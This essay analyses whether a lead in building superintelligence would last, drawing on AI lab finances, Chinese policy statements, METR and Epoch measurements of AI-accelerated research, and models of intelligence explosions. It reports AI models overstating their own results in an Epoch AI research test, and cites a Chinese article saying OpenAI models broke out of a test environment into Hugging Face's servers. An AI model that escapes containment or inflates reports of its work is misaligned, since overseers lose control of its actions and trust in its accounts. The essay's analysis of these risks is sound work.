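Executives who think investing too little is much riskier than investing too much therefore need another reason. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater, and explained that Alphabet could use any surplus data centers for its other businesses. That reason would apply even in a market with many winners. Mark Zuckerberg's reason is closer to a winner-take-all belief. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred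 billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived would be worse.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

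Existing demand could explain much of the increase. Anthropic (2025) reported that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in the first eight months of 2025. It then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. The cloud companies also have orders to fill, since Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing power, most of it from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

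But those orders are worth something only if Anthropic can pay for them, which depends on whether its own bet succeeds. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The $9.7 billion is for products that nobody has bought yet, although companies in many competitive industries have to spend heavily just to keep next year's product from falling behind.

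### Has anyone pulled ahead?

Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of what companies spent on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 12 percent to 40 percent, and Google's from 7 percent to 21 percent. Even if these estimates overstate Anthropic's gains, they don't fit the idea that an early leader keeps the market.

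They do fit the weaker reading of the pitch deck. These three companies' combined share rose from 69 to 88 percent, so the group became harder to join even as its members changed rank.

Anthropic's lead then came under pressure. In June 2026, Axios ranked the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and about 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had cut its prices several times, and software engineers were increasingly using its models. Mowshowitz also attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to their rivals. Growth of 47 percent in three months is still very fast, and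 in November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest model first and OpenAI's second. Even so, a customer who always wanted the best model would have had reason to keep accounts with both companies.

Many companies use several AI models. In a 2025 Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 chief information officers, 37 percent said their companies used five or more, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Switching is fairly easy because customers mostly pay for what they use. The big cloud companies also sell competing models, and McEachran reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners.

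Anthropic answered OpenAI's price cuts with discounts of its own. The cuts show that no company can yet charge what it likes, but they don't rule out a single winner, because a company might accept thin profits for years to become the only one left. The venture investor Jonathan Tower told Forlini that people were confusing the size of the AI opportunity with the profits of the companies pursuing it. He thought AI could transform the economy and still cause some of the most spectacular investment losses of a generation.

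Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only partly constrain what AI labs can charge. Menlo estimated that these models' share of business use fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. They still limit prices for work that doesn't need the best model, because customers can switch to them if a lab charges too much.

### What could make a lead last

The first argument for a lasting advantage is that few newcomers could raise the money to match the leading companies' computing capacity. In 2026, Anthropic announced agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. But this protects the leading companies from newcomers and gives them little protection from each other. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from Google and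 SpaceX, both of which train competing models.

Investors' expectations can reinforce an advantage in computing power. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, written by a venture investor, describes a loop in which an ambitious story attracts capital, the capital pays for computing power and researchers, and the better models make the story more believable. On this account, a company could pull ahead partly because investors expected it to. The loop can also break, and the writer, who had once doubted that OpenAI could keep its technical lead, concluded that the company had lost it.

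He thought he had been wrong about OpenAI's products and brand. Hundreds of millions of people were used to ChatGPT and had little reason to try something else. This kind of advantage may outlast any particular model, and it is probably stronger among consumers than among businesses, which compare prices and can move work between suppliers. OpenAI has begun selling advertising on ChatGPT and announced in October 2026 that it had 100,000 advertisers.

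Data could also help the largest companies, because they see more of what users ask for and where models fail. How much it helps depends on which data they are allowed to use for training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage.

AI-assisted research is the best argument that the gap between leading companies could start to grow, as it does in theories of strategic advantage. A lab whose models sped up its research could use the results to build better models sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, though that does not mean they made eight times as much progress. As in those theories, the gap would grow only if rivals couldn't do the same or copy the results. When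 Anthropic tells investors that it will lose unless it automates research, it implies that it expects its rivals to automate theirs.

Investors' measurements of such advantages can quickly become outdated. On June 2, 2026, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's business a quality score of 8.2 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. The durability of each company's advantage made up a fifth of the score. By October, developers were moving toward OpenAI. PitchBook had cautioned that three of the five parts of its score depended on figures the companies had not yet published.

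### Does the money make slowing down harder?

Anthropic must pay much of what it has committed to spend on computing power whether or not customers use it. Its total commitments, including leased chips, could reach $750 billion. As of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. To meet its commitments, the company wrote in its filing, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

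Money already spent should not affect a decision to slow down, because it can't be recovered. But a company that slows down must still make the future payments it has already committed to, from whatever it earns. If Anthropic stopped improving its models while others continued, it could lose customers at once and still owe the payments. If all the leading labs slowed down together, customers would have no better model to switch to. The labs might become more profitable for a while, because they could use research computers to serve customers and would have less need to cut prices. These commitments therefore give a company a strong reason to refuse to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement for all the leading labs to slow down.

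Anthropic's conduct fits this reasoning. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, days after filing confidential papers to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic would on its own initiative let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a lab with no debts would also lose customers by slowing down alone, so this is weak evidence that the debts changed Anthropic's behavior. A comparison with Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising business, would be more informative. If financial commitments matter a great deal, Google should find it easier to slow down.

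Shareholders will have little formal power to make Anthropic speed up. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will be able to choose a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance profit against its stated public purpose. Investors can't easily say they weren't warned, because Anthropic told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But suppliers can still demand payment, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep employees who own stock.

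The clearest evidence that investors resist restraint is that Andreessen Horowitz helped launch the Leading the Future super PAC. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already used the idea of an AI race with China to argue against safety regulation. Transformer quotes an essay in which he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". His firm owns stakes in many AI startups, so it would have reason to fight costly rules even if he expected dozens of those startups to succeed.

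## Does China share the belief?

In warning about Chinese dominance, Andreessen assumes that China is trying to win the same contest. China's leaders want to lead the world in AI, as their 2017 plan made clear, but that doesn't mean they believe whoever comes second will never recover. In its plans, the Chinese government treats AI mainly as a way to improve the economy, while several company leaders are openly pursuing AGI. In 2026 Party publications also began to discuss an intelligence explosion, though mostly as a danger.

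### What the government plans

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI. Transformer found that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ program, it aims to spread a technology through many industries. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and address demographic problems.

China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer concludes that Chinese policymakers think of AI as a general-purpose technology rather than something like a nuclear weapon. An early lead in a general-purpose technology can still bring military dominance, as when Britain used steamships against China in the First Opium War. But steam power took generations to spread, so the comparison doesn't suggest that officials expect a sudden victory.

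The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 comes closer to AGI, with a cautious commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It could mean AGI in the American sense, or just AI with many uses, which already exists. An American reader might therefore see an AGI program where officials meant useful software, though an official who did expect AGI would probably use the same words.

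Some official language is more competitive. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, writes in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic question about whether China can seize the opportunities of "this round" of technological revolution (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). The phrase "this round" implies that there will be other rounds. Yu also quotes the Party leadership's call to seize the "commanding heights", but that call is about AI's industrial applications.

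Yu expects faster progress to help the follower. He writes that AI is moving toward "self-evolution" and that the time between new versions of the best models has fallen from months to weeks since 2024. He adds that leading Chinese companies can often catch up on key technologies within one or two release cycles. Aschenbrenner also expected progress to speed up, but concluded that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

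They disagree about what happens to the gap between leader and follower. Suppose each new version doubles a model's capability, and versions start coming out every month instead of every six months. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader's model goes from being twice as capable to 64 times as capable. If the follower instead stays one version behind, its delay shrinks to a month and the leader's model is still only twice as capable. Yu's argument depends on something like the second case. He takes his figures on cycle length from his academy's monitoring, but his claim about catching up may be partly meant as encouragement.

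Party writers have also warned against exaggerating what AI is. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in June 2026 by Hongqi Wengao, another Party theory magazine, Yang Jianlei called AI a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. He thought mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgment. He wanted China to stop copying the Western approach of piling up computing power and electricity, and to use its factories, data and power supply to find a different path. He also admitted that China still depended on foreigners for advanced training chips, so it could not easily have followed the approach he rejected.

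In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should run "both fast and steadily", like a fine horse. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), on Qiushi's website, explained that AI development stagnates without speed and is reckless without stability. A government with this policy is unlikely to stop developing AI voluntarily, but it could pursue the policy without expecting a single winner.

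### Companies that want AGI

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Most have far less money for it than their American rivals. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including money from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly five times what Zhipu had raised on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses, so Zhipu's fundraising is a poor guide to what the largest Chinese companies could spend.

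These companies can't buy all the chips they want, which makes their low spending weaker evidence of low expectations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for labs with few advanced chips and less capital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the companies are racing in other ways, by making models cheaper to run, getting businesses to adopt them and putting them into machines.

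Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Chinese AI*) that China's AI community cares less than America's about AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion and more about practical applications. His host saw support for this in Chinese companies' practice of releasing their models' weights and publishing their methods. A company that expected a small lead to become permanent would have reason to keep its discoveries secret, but one that is behind has less to lose by sharing them and can win users with free models.

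The podcast also cited China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration allowed the sales. A government that expected AGI to decide the competition within a few years would presumably take every useful chip it could get, while one that expected a longer competition might refuse them to give its own chipmakers customers. The refusal is fairly good evidence that China's government didn't believe in a short race, though the H20 was a weakened chip and Chinese buyers were still smuggling better ones.

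Company leaders have since become more willing to talk about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they accept only part of the winner-take-all argument, because theories of decisive advantage usually depend on AI far surpassing human ability.

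### Scientists who expect a different route

Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Two of them, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI must be embodied, meaning able to interact with the physical world. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. If they are right, progress toward AGI depends less on data centers, where America leads, and more on manufacturing, where China is strong. Progress might also be slower, because a robot can't practice in the real world as quickly as software can run.

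Other scientists have taken superintelligence seriously for years. Huang Tiejun, a former president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about very advanced AI in 2015, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

The Party's press has published a scientist who accepts that superintelligence is possible but rejects racing to build it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the subject with a commentator from the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily (2026). He thought that training models on people's feedback, the current method of teaching them human values, would probably fail for a superintelligence. He said that building the world's first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He warned against an arms race and preferred to go slightly slower.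 China Daily published the English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

### Are Americans projecting?

Yi-Ling Lu argued in Transformer that American policymakers and technology leaders project their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told her that the Communist Party thinks about AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals in five years. Graham Webster of Stanford said Americans tell a heroic story about one lab or system taking humanity into a new era, and that he doesn't see such a "messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Ng wanted Americans to judge China on its own terms, and thought the race framing crowded out more useful policies.

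A researcher at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, made the same contrast when introducing an essay by Di in *China's AI Strategy*. She also called America's pursuit of superintelligence "messianic." The word is unusual enough that these analysts may have influenced one another. The Chinese plans themselves are stronger evidence than the analysts' agreement, because anyone can read them.

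Some Chinese scholars also object to the American framing. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) criticize treating AI like nuclear technology, which ignores how differently the two work and affect the world. They also criticize treating competition between China and the United States as a new Cold War, which leaves out every other country and company. A belief in decisive advantage often involves both analogies, as the proposal for a Manhattan Project did.

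The projection argument is a convincing criticism of Americans who treat the 2017 plan as proof that China is racing to AGI, but it is less convincing as an account of what Chinese leaders privately think. Ng attributes China's focus on applications partly to a lack of chips, and China might change its strategy if it got more of them.

### The case that China might be racing

Public plans that omit AGI are weak evidence against a secret program. A government racing for a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its effort secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

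A program on the American scale would be hard to hide, though, because it would need enormous data centers. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its computing power, but Transformer found no concerted move by the government to do so. A smaller program would be easier to hide, but it would have to win with far less computing power than the American labs have.

China's security services and armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) concludes that China's advanced AI systems pose a "serious and growing threat" to American national security. They could pose this threat even if nobody in Beijing expected a decisive advantage, since armies also want AI for ordinary tasks such as finding targets and breaking into networks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned about political stability at home, saying that AI could threaten the Party's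 grip on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026).

The best reason for doubt is that Chinese official statements have been changing quickly since Transformer published its account in the spring. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted that Xi's July speech addressed loss of control over AI. It also cited a Reuters report that China was considering restrictions on its most capable models, which might include fewer open-weight releases. In September, China's AI regulator warned of loss of control and a national standards committee issued a new safety framework, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

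These statements are about risk, but an official who believes that AI could escape human control must also believe that it could become extremely powerful. Transformer predicted that once Chinese models became dangerous, probably within six months, Beijing would face much the same incentives as Washington, which would make China more cautious about releasing models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether China was trying to keep a lead.

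Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which leaves open the possibility that it will later. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon, and notes that a breakthrough in self-improving AI did not seem imminent in China. Chinese leaders may find it easier to dismiss a race to superintelligence if they don't expect to win it.

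### The *Qiushi* article

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted in a post by jacquesthibs, considered this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. He had been one of the main critics of the idea that China was racing to AGI, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the article's importance.

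The article's authority is still uncertain. According to the post, the article did not call for a slowdown, and some may read it as the journal's own view and not as a change in government policy. The wording is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean an "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself without limit. But the warning about human survival is hard to interpret as ordinary enthusiasm for new technology.

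The journal's website had published a milder version of the argument in July. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, described how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, and blamed America's market-led policy for giving too little attention to safety. He argued that the answer was faster regulation and "by no means" a refusal to develop AI. The November article extended an argument that Party outlets were already making, so it is less likely to have reflected only one editor's unusual views.

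People who fear an intelligence explosion hold a winner-take-all belief only if they also think the winner could control its own AI. The *Qiushi* warning casts doubt on whether it could. The warning is closer to what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine than to the dominance doctrine, because a country gains little from being first to build an AI it can't control.

A reader could still draw the opposite conclusion, as Vance may have done from *AI 2027*. Chinese officials could fear an intelligence explosion and still worry more about a rival that refused to pause. An essay published by CISS, a security center at Tsinghua University, describes scientists and policymakers who meet at conferences, agree that AI could threaten human survival, and then return to fierce competition.

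### Have American statements changed Chinese views?

American ideas about AI do reach Chinese readers. In August 2026, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu Huashen, 2026), a column on a popular Chinese finance site, summarized Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, including its forecast of an intelligence explosion, and described a contest between nations over chips and energy. The column presented all this as part of an introduction to existential risk, so its readers learned about the race and the danger together.

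The most direct evidence that American words affected a Chinese debate is a remark made at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks of New America was there when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is plausible, because their opponents could now reply that China would be restraining itself while the United States tried to win. But the remark came from one unnamed person, Sacks passed it on to Transformer, and it doesn't show that China dropped or weakened any rule. Chinese officials talked more about loss of control over AI in the following year.

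Chinese writers have also used American statements to contrast the two countries. The *People's Daily* commentator who interviewed Zeng remarked that some developed countries were developing superintelligence at full speed. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (Mei, 2026) interprets the order as part of an American effort to turn AI into a project of national strategic competition. China's foreign ministry was more diplomatic, saying that it "attaches importance" to the new term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The order makes American official language as ambiguous as China's, since "super intelligence" can now mean any AI.

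The effect of these statements is hard to separate from the effect of events. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) expected geopolitical competition to intensify because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do and because power was concentrating in a few technology companies. Li Yan works at a Chinese institute for international relations and would have had reason to worry about such a model even if no American had mentioned a race. American chip controls are also an influence. Yang argued that being cut off from foreign technology would help push China away from the Western reliance on computing power. If he is right, the controls may have made China more determined to rely on itself and less inclined to join the race Americans describe.

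## Would the first country or company to build superintelligence gain a lasting advantage?

The belief that the first builder of superintelligence will dominate everyone else rests on four premises. AI must speed up its own development, and the leader must keep its discoveries from rivals, turn its lead into power before they respond, and stay in control of its own AI. In 2024 Aschenbrenner supported the first premise with trend lines and relied heavily on analogies for the others. Researchers have since measured some of what he had to guess, especially how much AI helps to build better AI.

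### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI researchers were divided in 2023 on whether AI could greatly speed up technological progress. A survey that year led by Katja Grace, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct, a result that had barely changed since 2016.

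The best evidence about the present comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

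The published case for this estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Together, the central estimates imply that AI assistance has added about 70 percent to the old pace of progress.

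Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The estimate is more credible because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

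METR's view of the risk also changed within a few months. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. In November, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had in July. It still considered the risk of catastrophe low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

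The length of tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly. In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that took skilled people an hour. By November 2026, that task length was up to 27 hours for public models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Such figures are noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low because METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Her January guess now looks close, although METR has switched to harder tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

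In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before later training teaches it to be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls about as much in seven months as it previously did in four years.

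AI may not be the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a jump OpenAI couldn't repeat. Broader capability indexes also show no matching break in trend. METR suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

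AI does much worse when it has to do research on its own. For "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

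*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering needed to investigate questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

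The pace of progress could double despite these failures. Suppose engineering takes half of a research project's time, and deciding what to try and interpreting the results take the other half. An AI that did all the engineering instantly would double the pace of research, but further improvements in its coding would not raise it any more. Research could therefore speed up a great deal without AI having good ideas of its own, but an intelligence explosion would probably require AI that has them.

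Forecasts of when that might happen vary widely. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gave Google roughly a 30 percent chance of reporting by late 2027 that a threshold had been crossed.

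### How explosive could progress become?

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what would turn faster progress into an explosion. Many recent models of self-improving AI use the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, t is time, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly the rate of improvement depends on capability. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is even slightly greater, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since something would stop the process first, but the equation implies very abrupt change as that time approaches.

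Ord thinks the equation makes such growth look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI helps to build a better system, which can contribute to the next one only after it is built. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is at least a month, at most twelve cycles fit into a year. Each cycle makes a finite improvement, so capability can't reach infinity that year, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

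Growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the cycles shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are trying to improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if the cycles lasted 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

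Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress in an intelligence explosion would accelerate as AI took over the research, continue for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

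A fixed head start gives a larger advantage as growth accelerates. For example, a follower might be on the same path as the leader but six months behind. If the leader's capability at time t is A = 1/(T − t), the simplest curve that reaches infinity at a finite date T, then the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower twelve months before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before.

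The advantage would shrink again once the leader leveled off, but it might last if the follower leveled off at a lower point. Ord lists several limits that could stop an explosion long before intelligence reached its theoretical maximum, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. A country with much worse chips might level off below its rival.

Ord's analysis also limits what METR's findings can show. Whether growth explodes depends on how generation times and returns to research behave far beyond the range observed so far. A year of acceleration is some evidence for an explosion, but not proof that one is under way. Ord adds that AI could cause many of the same dangers without an explosion. If it made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

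### Can the leader keep its lead?

The best American models are probably less than a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. In mid-2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more, and David Sacks estimated it at six to nine months. Comparisons of public models could understate the gap, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

This lead is surprisingly short given how much more computing power American companies have. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site's capacity equals 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million.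 Epoch expects the Chinese site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third each year, roughly the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, a lab with 7 percent of the leader's computing power would need almost two and a half years to match the leader's current model. Chinese labs are much closer than that. Part of the explanation is that comparing two data centers is a poor way to compare two countries' computing power, since Chinese companies can use several sites at once, rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. Chinese labs also narrow the gap by copying the leader's work.

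Distillation and published research help followers catch up. Knowing that a method works also helps, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Open-weight models also spread knowledge, but they help leaders as well as followers. When Chinese labs publish their best models, American labs can learn from them while keeping their own methods secret.

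American labs have become more careful about what they reveal. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data, he acknowledged it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. These precautions may slow copying, but can do little against a spy who already works at the lab.

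Computing power should matter more as AI takes over research. In one model that Ord discusses, AI research labor equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. A country that stole the best AI system would gain its efficiency but not the chips to run it. With 7 percent of the leader's computing power, that country could run only 7 percent as many copies. The leader's progress might be less than fourteen times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. But even if the pace of research grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the leader would still progress almost four times as fast.

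This is the best argument that a lead of months could grow into a much longer one. It holds only if China remains short of chips, which seems likely for the next few years. Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The exact gap is uncertain, since Anthropic used an estimate that put Huawei's 2026 output higher, at 4 percent of Nvidia's.

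The United States could close much of its gap with China by selling it chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that opposes such sales, estimates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers would probably want the chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and expects that for at least the next few years developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

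The argument from computing power is weaker for a single company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have access to huge numbers of advanced chips, and the market leader has changed often so far, which gives little reason to think any of them could keep the others from catching up.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country with superintelligence would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defense. But James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2025 chapter for a RAND collection that rivals could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

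Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker wants a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, each one needs about a 99.96 percent chance of success, because 0.9996 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.9. The defender can make the attack even harder by adding launchers or decoys.

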